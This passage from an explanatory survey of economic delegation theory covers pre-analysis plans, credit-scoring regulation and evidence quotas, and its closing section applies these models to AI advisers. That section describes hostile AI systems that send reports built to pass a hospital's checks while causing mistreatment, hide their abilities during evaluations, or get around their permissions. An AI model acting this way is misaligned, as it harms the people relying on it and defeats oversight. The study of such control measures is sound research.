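In the first, the researcher commits to an algorithm. The algorithm may try hundreds of models, but it must fit the model used for each person on other people's data. In the second, she commits only to a way of dividing the data. For example, one colleague gets the first half of the sample and another gets the second. Each studies their half however they like and returns a formula for predicting earnings, which the researcher uses to adjust the outcomes in the other half. The colleagues must not share what they learn. Neither can bias the estimate, even if both want a large effect, because neither has seen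 the outcomes that their formula will adjust. With two colleagues and a large sample, the estimate is about as precise as any method could make it, under conditions that most common prediction methods meet.

A researcher who commits early must also be restricted in her choice of method, since she could otherwise commit to an estimator that is biased towards the answer she wants. The Econometric Society, which publishes the journal where Spiess's article appeared, has required authors to register their experiments since January 2026, but this requirement does not limit them to unbiased estimators.

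Spiess's results also rely on randomisation, which lets a journal verify from the design alone that an estimator is unbiased. Economists often have no experiment and instead choose a model's parameters to reproduce selected features of the data, called moments. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) shows that a researcher who can choose the moments can make any parameter value the unique solution, often with little increase in the standard errors implied by the model. The paper discusses restricting the choice of moments, asking researchers to justify it, and having them commit to it in advance.

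### When the researcher can leave results out

Under Spiess's rule, the researcher applies her estimator to all the data. If she could discard the worker's result whenever it was $40, her reported estimates would average $180 instead of $110. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) studies a researcher who can hide results but cannot falsify them. The reader does not know which results exist, so the researcher can always claim that a missing one was never available.

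In the simplest example, a researcher may have results from two sites. Each site gives an estimate of the same effect θ, with a standard error of 1. The reader thinks the experiment succeeded at site 1 with probability 0.9 and at site 2 with probability 0.5, independently. The reader wants to test whether the effect is positive and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The researcher always wants the test to come out positive.

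For a single site, the test is positive if the estimate is above 1.645. For both sites, it is positive if the sum of the estimates divided by √2 is above 1.645. If the reader applies this test to whatever the researcher reports, a researcher with both results can report site 1, site 2, or the two together, which gives her three chances at a positive test. Her risk of a false positive is then about 11%. In a version with ten possible sites, Kasy and Spiess find an average risk close to 50%.

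The table compares this rule with three others. The figures are calculated from their model and averaged over which sites succeed.

| Reader's rule | Positive tests if θ = 0 | Positive tests if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever she reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use only site 1 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Test the sites she registered in advance | 4.8% | 72% |

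Registration gives the reader almost as many correct positives as the naive rule while keeping false positives below 5%. In this example, the researcher knows which sites succeeded before she sees their results. If both sites succeeded, registering both gives her the best chance of detecting a positive effect, so she has no reason to hide one.

The reader cannot get the same outcome unless the researcher sends a message in advance. Suppose he accepts an estimate of 2 from site 1 when site 2 failed to produce one. A researcher with 2 from site 1 and −1 from site 2 can then hide the second result and get a positive test, although the two results together would not pass. Any workable rule must therefore be *monotone*, meaning that reporting more results never hurts the researcher. Kasy and Spiess prove that, without an advance message, the reader can use only monotone rules that ignore the researcher's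 private expertise.

If the researcher sends a message before seeing the data, the decision rule must still be monotone given that message, but different messages can lead to different rules. She must also prefer the message that truthfully reflects what she knows. The reader can achieve everything such messages make possible by offering a menu of decision rules and letting her choose one before she sees the data. Kasy and Spiess compare this to aligned delegation, but their reader knows what the researcher wants, while Frankel's principal doesn't know what the agent wants. If the reader and the researcher shared the same goal, she could send the message after seeing the data.

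For hypothesis tests, the best menu contains every test that would keep the risk of a false positive within the limit if all the results were available. Once the researcher picks a test, the reader assumes the worst about any result she does not report. If she registers a test that adds the estimates from both sites and then reports only site 1, the test cannot be positive, however large that estimate is, because the missing one might have been very negative. Missing results can only make a positive test less likely, so the reader needs to check the risk of a false positive only for the complete data.

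This severity makes effects harder to detect when experiments fail for innocent reasons. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with 208 academics' forecasts of how well various incentives would motivate people to press buttons. If a researcher knows that she will have results for two of the incentives, the best plan detects an effect 52% of the time and a standard test 50%. If the first result has a 50% chance of being available and the second 70%, the best plan detects an effect 32% of the time. A researcher limited to standard tests should then register only the second incentive.

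None of these rules prevents fraud, since the model assumes that every result she reports is genuine. Publication decisions also affect which studies researchers carry out. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) study how journals should make these decisions when researchers choose a study's design and may manipulate its findings.

### When the regulator cannot see the whole function

A regulator may also want to restrict the function a bank uses to score borrowers. Unlike the estimators above, this function may be too complicated for the regulator to examine in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, assume that the regulator sees only a summary of it, a linear regression of the scores on a few chosen variables. The bank wants accurate predictions, while the regulator may also want similar scores for different groups or care more about losses in a recession.

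The regulator can allow only scoring rules simple enough for the summary to describe completely. It then controls the whole rule but loses the accuracy of a complex model. Alternatively, it can allow any model whose summary has the coefficients it specifies. Blattner and colleagues show that a lender who minimises squared error then follows the regulator's instructions for the part of the model that the summary covers and chooses the rest as it prefers.

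Suppose the two sides disagree only about the ideal scores, and both have quadratic loss. With simple models, the regulator's loss is the squared size of what the summary misses in the regulator's ideal scoring function. With complex models, it is the squared size of what the summary misses in the difference between the two sides' ideal functions. For simple models to be better for the regulator, the disagreement usually has to be large or the need for complexity small.

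The regulator should therefore choose a summary that covers the points of disagreement, much as a school should fix only the totals on which its teachers might differ. In one example, a home-equity credit line is a good sign about a borrower in normal times but a bad sign in a recession. A summary based on past defaults does not change how the lender treats these credit lines, even if past defaults explain more of the scores overall.

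Blattner and colleagues tested this on credit records, using a model with more than 500 variables trained on over 200,000 borrowers. An unrestricted lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Limiting the lender to a very simple model narrowed this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions much worse. With a complex model and a summary of the variables that best explained the scores, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the summary instead used the variables most closely related to differences between the groups, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good. To choose those variables, the regulator has to know what it and the lender disagree about, whereas a journal can require unbiased estimates without knowing which answer the researcher wants.

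## Taking advice from an expert who chooses the evidence

A researcher under Spiess's rule chooses how to analyse an experiment that already exists. Many advisers also choose what evidence to produce. A manager may design the review of her own staff, for example, and a drug company designs the trials that a regulator will read. Such an adviser can choose an evaluation that reveals little, even if she cannot falsify the result. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, ask what a principal should do if he knows neither what the adviser wants nor what evidence she could supply. Their answer is a quota, which applies even to a single decision.

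### Committing before the evidence exists

The principal moves first and announces a decision rule. The adviser then picks a source of evidence from those available to her. The principal can see how the source works and the result it produces, and he acts as his rule requires. Unlike Frankel's agent, who already has the information and might misreport it, this adviser cannot misreport anything, but she may prefer that both she and the principal remain uninformed.

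The expert has what Frankel calls altruistic preferences with private costs, meaning her utility is the principal's plus a private term, c(a), that depends only on the action. The principal does not know c, which can have any shape and size. He also does not know which sources of evidence she has, beyond a minimum set that may be empty.

In the leading example, a chief executive is cutting staff. A division's manager wants the firm to do well, but she also cares about the size of her division. She might enjoy running a large team, prefer a small one because it is easier to manage, or have some ideal size in mind. The chief executive announces that the division will lose 10% of its staff, whatever the evaluations show. The manager chooses the evaluation plan, which determines who goes. Since every plan leads to the same headcount, her preference about size doesn't affect her choice, and she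 picks the plan that best identifies the people the firm should let go.

Suppose 30% of a large division's staff are unproductive. The firm gains 1 by dismissing an unproductive employee, loses 1 by dismissing a productive one, and gains nothing by keeping anyone. With no evidence, the chief executive should keep everyone, because dismissing an employee at random loses 0.4 on average. With a perfect evaluation, he would dismiss only the unproductive 30% and gain an average of 0.3 per employee in the division.

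The quota in the model is a probability, so it can apply to a single employee. With a quota of 22.5%, the chief executive dismisses someone who fails a perfect evaluation with probability 3/4 and keeps anyone who passes. Without an evaluation, he dismisses the employee with probability 22.5%. The design of the evaluation and the 30% figure determine how often each result occurs, so the manager cannot change the overall probability of dismissal. One decision is therefore enough here, whereas Frankel's principal needs several. If the manager could falsify the result, she could always report a pass, and the chief executive would have to fix the number of dismissals across a group.

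### When the principal knows the adviser

Bergemann and colleagues first suppose that the principal knows both the adviser's preferences and her sources of evidence. He can then do as well as if he had chosen the evidence himself, and they give two ways he can achieve this.

One way for the principal to get the best evidence is to punish the expert for supplying anything else. If she supplies the best evidence, he acts on it as he sees fit. Otherwise, he takes the action that minimizes c, the private term in her payoff. She has reason to comply both to avoid this punishment and because the principal's own payoff, which she shares, is higher with the best evidence.

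The other is a quota equal to how often the principal would take each action if he had the best evidence. A manager who can run a perfect evaluation would have to dismiss 30%. To set this quota, the principal needs to know what evidence she can supply, but not her private feelings.

The punishment is much riskier if the chief executive is mistaken about the manager. Suppose he believes that she wants a large division and can run a perfect evaluation, so he threatens to dismiss everyone unless she runs one. If she can't run any evaluation, he has to carry out the threat, and the firm loses 0.4 per employee, compared with 0.12 under a 30% quota. If she can run the evaluation but wants a tiny division, she would welcome the dismissals and may withhold the evidence to bring them about.

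Gao and Luo (2023), in *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, study a setting where punishment is safer because the adviser can produce any evidence and everyone knows her preferences. The principal can therefore insist on full disclosure and punish anything vaguer as severely as possible. Gao and Luo also look for outcomes that the principal can achieve whatever the two parties initially believe about the state, whereas a quota has to depend on those beliefs.

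### Decision loss and agency loss

When the principal knows neither the adviser's preferences nor what evidence the adviser has, Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the principal gets and what he could have secured had he known both. The benchmark therefore assumes the best evidence the adviser can supply, which may fall well short of full information.

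Regret has two parts. The *decision loss* is what the principal would lose, if he had the best available evidence, by following his rule instead of acting as he sees fit. The *agency loss* is the further loss when the rule leads the adviser to choose other evidence.

A principal who always takes the best action given the evidence has no decision loss, but his agency loss can be as large as the whole value of full information. In the example, suppose the manager wants to keep everyone and can run either a perfect evaluation or none. She runs none, the chief executive keeps everyone, and the firm forgoes the entire 0.3. A manager who wants a small division can cause nearly as large a loss with an evaluation that flags all of the unproductive employees and almost as many productive ones. Someone it flags is only slightly more likely than not to be unproductive, so the chief executive dismisses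 everyone it flags, nearly 60% of the staff, and gains almost nothing.

A quota has the opposite weakness. It causes no agency loss, because every adviser wants the evidence that serves the principal best under that quota. But it sometimes forces an action that is clearly wrong given the evidence. With a quota of 22.5%, both managers run the perfect evaluation if they can. The firm gains 0.225, and its regret of 0.075 is entirely decision loss.

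### Why no compromise does better

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best quota has a worst-case regret at least as low as that of any rule that accepts a little of each loss, such as one that dismisses more people when the evidence against them is strong.

The proof starts with the best quota, q*, and the kinds of evidence under which its regret is highest. No other quota does better under all of them. If one did, the principal could lower his worst regret by moving slightly from q* towards it.

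Now take any other rule, and let q be the mix of actions it produces when the adviser supplies only the minimum evidence. For at least one of the worst cases of q*, call it E, a quota of q would leave at least as much regret as q* does. Suppose the adviser can supply either E or the minimum. There are two possibilities:

- The rule produces the same mix, q, in both cases. The principal then gets at most what a quota of q would give him with E, whichever she supplies.
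- The rule produces a different mix for E. Some adviser prefers q to that mix so strongly that she supplies the minimum evidence. The principal then gets at most what a quota of q would give him with the minimum, which is no more than it would give him with E.

Either way, his regret is at least as high as the worst regret under q*. As in Frankel's theorem, the argument relies on advisers who care enormously about the mix of actions. Asking the adviser about her preferences and sources of evidence does not help either, and the best rule ignores her answers.

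The result also holds for other ways of judging a rule. Let U* be the payoff the principal could have secured and U the payoff he gets. Regret is U* − U, while a max-min principal looks only at U. The *competitive ratio* is the share of U* that a rule guarantees, and a rule guarantees the share r if rU* − U is never above zero. All three criteria use the expression wU* − U, where the weight w is 1 for regret, 0 for max-min and r for the competitive ratio, and the proof works for any non-negative w.

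For the max-min principal, however, the result is weaker than it seems. His best quota is the mix of actions he would choose with the minimum evidence. If the minimum is no evidence, the chief executive keeps everyone and ignores the manager. He would get the same guarantee by acting freely on whatever evidence arrives, since more evidence never hurts a principal who uses it well. Frankel's max-min principal can do better than ignoring his agent because he knows she has observed the states. A principal who cannot count on the adviser knowing anything needs a criterion like regret, which penalises him for wasting evidence she could have supplied.

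### Computing a quota

With two actions, the best quota balances the risk of dismissing too few people against the risk of dismissing too many. Here q is the quota, and the share of unproductive staff stays at 30%.

The quota is too low if the evaluation is good. The worst evaluation of this kind flags a share s of the staff, including all of the unproductive ones. Dismissing everyone it flags would gain 0.3 − (s − 0.3) = 0.6 − s. The quota lets the chief executive dismiss only a fraction q/s of them, so his regret is

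(1 − q/s)(0.6 − s).

This is largest when s = √(0.6q), where it equals (√0.6 − √q)².

The quota is too high if the evaluation is poor. In the worst case there is no evaluation, so the chief executive dismisses people at random and loses 0.4 each time. His regret is then 0.4q.

Raising q reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the best quota makes them equal. They are equal at q = 22.5%, where the worst-case regret is 0.09. The table shows the same calculation for other divisions, using Bergemann and colleagues' formulas.

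| Share of staff who are unproductive | Best quota | Worst regret with the quota | Worst regret when acting freely on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.076 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 35.9% | 0.087 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.086 | 0.50 |

The last column also gives the worst regret from ignoring the manager altogether. In the bottom two rows, dismissing too many people causes the most regret when the evaluation identifies some of the unproductive staff with certainty and reveals nothing about the rest.

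The best quota can differ from the share of people who deserve dismissal. If dismissing an unproductive employee gained the firm 2 instead of 1, the quota for the 30% division would rise to about 38%, because the chief executive would be willing to dismiss people on weaker evidence. Bergemann and colleagues show more generally that the quota for an action never falls when its rewards improve. It also never rises when the gains from the action in the states where it is right become more uneven but keep the same average.

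### Acting against the evidence

An obvious objection is that the chief executive will do things he knows to be wrong. After a perfect evaluation, he keeps a quarter of the employees it has shown to be unproductive. Without an evaluation, he dismisses more than a fifth of the staff at random.

The chief executive would gain by breaking the rule in either case, but a manager who expected this would change her behaviour. If he is known to waive the quota when there is no evidence, a manager who wants to keep everyone will make sure there is none. If he keeps to the quota without evidence but dismisses all 30% after a perfect evaluation, she will again prefer to run no evaluation, because she loses fewer people that way. The rule works only if he is committed to it in both cases. Random dismissals are mostly a threat, since a manager who can supply good evidence has no reason to withhold it.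 But if she has none, he has to carry them out, and he may find that hard to defend to the people he dismisses.

The quota helps only if enough managers would otherwise withhold evidence. Suppose that every manager can run a perfect evaluation. A chief executive who acts freely on the evidence gets 0.3 from each manager who runs it and nothing from each who doesn't. With the quota, he gets 0.225 from every manager, so the quota is better on average only if more than a quarter of them would withhold the evaluation without it.

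Knowing the adviser's preferences can remove much of the principal's loss. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a principal who knows what the adviser wants and has a probability distribution over what she can supply. They assume a more capable adviser can supply everything a less capable one can, and perhaps more. Because the more capable adviser can hide what she has, the principal cannot give her less than he would give a less capable one. Under the best rule, the principal either treats the adviser as he would if he knew her capabilities or, over some range, gives her no reward for supplying more.

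In the example, suppose the manager cares only about headcount and can run either a perfect evaluation or none. If she wants a small division, the chief executive can dismiss 30% after a perfect evaluation and nobody otherwise, so he never has to act against the evidence. If she wants a large one, he cannot dismiss more people with an evaluation than without. His best rule is then to set a quota of 30% if the chance that she can run the evaluation is above 2/7, and to keep everyone otherwise. The regret-minimising chief executive does not know which manager he has, so he has to use a quota for both.

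Like any quota, this one does badly if the principal has misjudged how often each state occurs. It also assumes that the adviser's private interests concern only how often the principal takes each action. That assumption does not fit an auditor who is especially keen to uncover one kind of wrongdoing, or a manager who wants to protect her least productive friends. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the adviser's utility could be any function of the action and the state, the optimal rule is still a quota, but the one suited to the minimum evidence, and its worst-case regret is no lower than that of acting freely on whatever evidence she supplies. The quota suited to the minimum evidence is also optimal if she might care only about the mix of actions and break ties against the principal. As long as she gives his payoff some weight, ties do no harm, because whatever evidence she likes best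 under a quota is also best for him.

### Pooling what several experts know

In the conclusion of the *Aligned Delegation* working paper, Frankel suggests that aligned rules could also help the principal consult several experts who each know a little. Economists have mostly looked for ways to play experts off against one another. Frankel points out that these schemes tend to fail if the experts can collude or if the principal does not know their biases, and that many require perfectly informed experts. Under an aligned rule, all the experts want the same outcome given the same information, so they have an incentive to share what they know.

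For example, suppose that two doctors review 100 scans and each has seen different parts of the patients' records. One is most afraid of missing an illness, and the other of raising false alarms. If they judge each scan separately, they may disagree even after sharing everything. Now suppose the hospital requires them to refer exactly 20 patients. Then

false alarms − missed illnesses = 20 − number of patients who are ill.

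The doctors cannot affect the right-hand side, so whenever they avoid missing an illness, they also avoid a false alarm. Both want to refer the 20 patients most likely to be ill, and each gains by telling the other what she knows.

Without such a rule, sharing information helps experts avoid errors but can make their recommendations less useful to the principal. *How sharing information can garble expert's advice* (Elliott, Golub and Kirilenko, 2014) shows this for experts who each recommend an action on a single question and who, like these doctors, weigh two kinds of error differently. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* (Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, 2021), a principal must hand a task to one of two biased and imperfectly informed experts. Competition leads the experts to exaggerate their biases, but a second expert can still benefit the principal, even one who is more biased than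 the first.

Frankel's suggestion needs a stronger condition when the experts remain uncertain after pooling what they know. They must rank cases whose states they can only estimate in the same way, as when cases come one at a time. They will agree on the ranking if each case has only two possible states, as with the scans, because everyone then ranks the cases by probability. Otherwise, their preferences must take one of the more specific forms that keep an agent aligned when cases come one at a time.

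No one seems to have developed the idea into a full theory. *Assignment mechanisms with public preferences and independent types* (Silva, 2021) extends delegation to several agents, who assign points to the alternatives. But the principal knows their preferences and gives an alternative extra credit when the agents who strongly favour it assign points to alternatives they like less. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) considers a chief executive who combines two experts' recommendations without knowing how their information is related, but it assumes the experts are honest.

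The model of Bergemann and colleagues has only one adviser, but their argument seems to extend to several. If each adviser's utility is the principal's plus a private term in the action, a quota holds all of the private terms constant. More evidence can then only help, so each adviser would want to supply whatever she has, as long as doing so takes no effort. If producing evidence does take effort, each may leave the work to the others, and a quota doesn't prevent that.

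## AI advisers whose aims are unknown

Under a quota, two doctors who fear different mistakes can still agree on whom to refer, because both would rather refer a sick patient than a healthy one. An AI system might not share even that preference. Its aims come from training, and the people who deploy it cannot directly observe them. Since 2025, economists have applied delegation theory to such systems, and several of their models allow for a *hostile* agent, which wants the principal to do as badly as possible.

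### What a hostile agent does to the guarantee

If the set of agent types includes a hostile one, whose utility is the negative of the principal's (−U_P), the max-min optimal rule is to ignore the agent. Under any mechanism, an agent can choose its messages without using what it knows about the states, which leaves the principal no better off than choosing the actions himself. A hostile agent sends the messages that are worst for the principal, so he does no better with a hostile agent either.

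Frankel's condition of increasing differences excludes a hostile agent, who would rather give the higher grade to the weaker student and so reverses the ranking. With four students and the grades 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the school's expected loss for the class is 0.13 if the ranking is honest, 0.33 if the school ignores the agent and 0.93 if the ranking is reversed. The loss from a hostile agent is higher under a budget of 2, which fixes only the sum of the grades. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent gives 1s to the two weakest students and 0s to the two strongest, for an expected loss of 2.13.

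A school can still gain from a ranking if it knows the probability that the agent is hostile. If the agent is hostile with probability q, below one half, and otherwise ranks honestly, the best list multiplies each grade's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2q. The share of the surplus falls from 60% to 60% × (1 − 2q)². At q = 10%, the grades are 0.26, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.74, and the share is 38%. As q approaches one half, all the grades approach 1/2.

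### Reports that must fit the known data

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital that must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. It knows that the treatment would help 40% of patients, but not which ones. If it ignores the AI, it treats nobody and gets 0.

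Suppose the hospital lets the AI see an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports how likely the treatment is to help in each group, and the hospital treats a group if the reported chance is at least one half. The hospital can check only that the two chances average 40% over all patients.

In the best case, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who would benefit and the AI reports this, so the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that the treatment helps nobody in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. These rates also average 40% across all patients, so the report passes the check. The hospital then treats the 60% of patients whom the treatment cannot help, and gets −0.6 per patient.

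A quota removes part of this risk. If the hospital always treats exactly 40% of patients and lets the AI choose them, a hostile AI can mistreat no more than 40%, so the worst case is −0.4, while the best case is still 0.4. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) adopt such a rule in their June revision of *Friend or Foe* and show that it never does worse than acting on a report. But the quota does not align a hostile AI, which will fill it with patients who do not benefit.

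### Why rare attributes are useful

In the 2025 version, the hospital has no quota and can protect itself only by choosing the attribute. Suppose the attribute marks slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the unmarked patients treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them would benefit. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the hospital's data. The AI can therefore influence only the treatment of the marked patients, and the payoff lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

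If the attribute marks exactly 20% of patients, a hostile AI can claim that half of the remaining 80% would benefit. The hospital would then treat that entire 80%, including every patient whom the treatment cannot help, and the worst case would double to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In general, if a share p of patients would benefit, with p below one half, the attribute must mark less than 1 − 2p of all patients to prevent this. If p is 25%, an attribute that marks 1% of patients exposes no more than 1% to mistreatment.

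The table compares the hospital's options. The last two columns average the best and worst cases, with different weights on the worst.

| Hospital's rule | Best case | Worst case | 20% weight on worst | 40% weight on worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on its report, attribute marks 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Act on its report, attribute marks just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
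| Let it choose the 40% to treat | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case results a frontier. Without a quota, the frontier runs from ignoring the AI to using the rare attribute, and then to using the common one. For each unit of gain in the best case, the hospital loses one unit in the worst case on the first stretch and two on the second. It should therefore use the common attribute if its weight on the worst case is below one third, the rare one if the weight is between one third and one half, and neither if it is higher. With a quota, the whole frontier is a straight line on which gains and losses are equal. Quotas reduce the hospital's exposure, but the AI is still not worth using when the worst case gets more than half of the weight.

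### Limiting what the AI can find out

Both versions of *Friend or Foe* also consider a restriction that does improve the trade-off. The hospital can choose inputs that might identify patients who are sure to benefit but that cannot identify patients who are sure not to benefit.

In an example from the 2026 revision, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted inputs and a quota of 4/9, the hospital's payoff is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst, for a weighted average of −1/9. Suppose instead that the inputs are restricted so that, whatever they show about a patient, the chance of benefit is never below 1/3, and that the hospital treats only 1/6 of patients. An aligned AI can still fill this quota with patients who are sure to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The worst group a hostile AI can choose is one in which a third benefit,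 for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted average is 1/36, slightly better than ignoring the AI.

This protection works best when the hospital is nearly indifferent about treating a group. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups in which the treatment helps 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients. As a hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop relying on the AI first for the 1/10 group, then for the 7/10 group and finally for the 4/9 group. Their formulas put the cutoffs at weights of about 0.56, 0.71 and 0.90, respectively. In the 1/10 group, the average chance of benefit is so low that no choice of inputs can keep a hostile AI from selecting patients who are very unlikely to benefit.

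All of this assumes that the hospital can find inputs with known limits on what they reveal. Fudenberg and Liang concede that they treat these limits as abstract choices and do not derive them from data. A capable AI might also extract more from an input than the hospital thought possible.

### Discounting extreme advice

A principal who can't restrict what an AI knows can still limit how far its advice moves him. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser that reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise might report anything. The best rule for a single decision uses a *trust region*. The principal adopts a reported belief if it falls inside the region, and otherwise replaces it with a belief on the region's edge.

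For example, suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, the adviser's estimate of the chance that it is true is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the principal has quadratic loss. If the adviser is truthful with probability 80%, the trust region runs from 0.33 to 0.67, so the principal accepts a report of 0.6 but treats 0.99 as 0.67. If the adviser is truthful with probability 95%, the region runs from 0.17 to 0.83.

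A hostile adviser prefers the reports that move the principal furthest, so extreme reports are more likely than moderate ones to come from a hostile adviser. In the 80% case, if a hostile adviser does as much harm as it can, the statement is true 67% of the time when the report is above the upper edge. The principal therefore has no reason to depart from the rule after seeing the report, so the rule works even if the principal can't commit to it in advance.

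When a statement can only be true or false, the region shrinks to the principal's prior belief once the probability of truthfulness is one half or less. Dworczak and Smolin show that this threshold can be much lower when there are more possibilities, in some cases as low as one divided by their number. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases and the adviser knows which. The advice is worthless only if all ten diseases are still equally likely after the adviser names one. A hostile adviser cannot ensure this if the probability of truthfulness is above 10%.

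### When abilities are unknown too

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops the assumption, made so far, that the principal knows what the agent can do. In its framework, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and what it can learn. The agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so passing a hard test proves that it has the ability, but failing does not prove that it lacks it. The principal commits to rules that set what the agent may do after an evaluation, and how it is rewarded, based on what it showed in the evaluation.

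Because a weaker agent cannot pose as a stronger one, the principal can implement some policies that would fail if agents could claim anything. As with quotas, the test of whether a policy can be implemented is cyclical monotonicity, but it now has two levels. First, the agent must not gain by swapping the actions assigned to different observations. Second, no cycle of agents, each posing as the next with a claim it can back up, may gain in total. The principal must also deter an agent from misrepresenting itself and then disobeying the rules it is given.

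In the standard example of a single decision with uniform states, the best cap for a bias of b is 1 − b. If a less able system has a bias of 0.3 and a more able one a bias of 0.1, the principal can offer a cap of 0.7 by default and 0.9 to a system that proves its greater ability, and neither has a reason to pretend. If the more able system has the larger bias instead, the principal would like to give it the lower cap, but it would then do better to appear less able. The best he can do with caps is to set the same one for both, about 0.78 if the two are equally likely and both are able to exceed it, so the evaluation doesn't help him.

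Bergemann, Koh and Morris also note that rewards for an AI need not cost money and can be as large as the designer likes. This challenges delegation theory's starting assumption that the principal cannot pay. In their model, the agent adds the reward to its own utility, so a designer who wants to offset a bias has to know how the reward compares with that utility. Frankel objected to paying teachers bonuses on the grounds that a school lacks this knowledge.

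### Delegating one task or everything

These models concern how to restrict an agent. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, examine when a principal should delegate at all. They prove that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. This requires that she would rank the available acts as the agent does once she learned what it believes and wants.

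Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks rain has a 50% chance, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent shares her values and puts the chance at either 60% or 40%, but she is sure its estimates are too cautious: rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. At a price of 90 cents, the agent will refuse the ticket even when its estimate is 60%, although she would buy if she knew that estimate. She should still let it decide, whatever the price. Between 40 and 60 cents, it buys exactly when it will rain, and at other prices it does what she would have done without it.

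An agent with different values can be worth using if it knows more or has what Herrmann and colleagues call greater *reach*, meaning better options. In one example, a principal can open any of three boxes and averages 0.67 per box by opening those with a non-negative expected value. An agent with the same beliefs and values has access to two more boxes and averages 1.9. The principal would gain from delegating even if the agent kept 1 per box for itself. Even a hostile agent can be worth using if its worst option is better for the principal than her own best option. But an agent with greater reach may also have access to much worse options.

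A principal who sets a quota likewise delegates only part of the decision. The agent chooses who gets the high grades, but not how many to give. A hostile agent disagrees with the principal about both.

### Which assumptions suit AI systems

Full hostility is an extreme assumption. Dworczak and Smolin stress that they use it because a principal may be unable to rule anything out, not because they expect sabotage. Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment as an open question. Suppose an AI gives weight w to the hospital's payoff and 1 − w to another aim. If that aim is to treat more patients, a quota aligns the AI for any w above zero. If it is to harm the hospital, the AI reverses its ranking when w is below one half.

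An AI may also have learned to pursue a measurable stand-in for the real goal, which Fudenberg and Liang mention as one source of misalignment. Under the 40% quota, the hospital gains from such an AI only if more than half of the patients it picks would benefit. If the AI picked at random, the hospital's payoff would be −0.08.

Assuming that the frequencies are known is reasonable for an established treatment but doubtful for a new task with no record. If the share of patients who would benefit fell to 20% and the hospital kept its quota of 40%, even a perfectly aligned AI would be worth nothing to the hospital. The random rule of He and colleagues does not require known frequencies, but it requires a known limit on the AI's bias, which is missing here.

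Fudenberg and Liang argue that a hospital can enforce a quota because it can count treatments more easily than it can judge them. This is plausible when people carry out what an AI recommends. But many AI systems now act for themselves. Bergemann, Koh and Morris model a prohibition as an infinite penalty, which no agent would choose to incur, but a system that can get around its permissions is not bound in this way. Quotas and budgets also restrict only the actions the principal has listed, and an AI with greater reach may have options that nobody thought to list.

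The models also assume that an AI system has stable preferences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris suggest reading "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent choices, and expect commercial pressure to make systems more coherent. Herrmann and colleagues admit that their assumption that the agent is rational rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, but argue that delegating to less transparent systems is even harder.

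Most of this work considers a single round of delegation. Over many rounds, a principal could learn from the results whether an AI is aligned, though Fudenberg and Liang point out that the early rounds would expose the principal to harm. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal who learned by trial and error when to delegate usually settled on the best policy. They caution that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.
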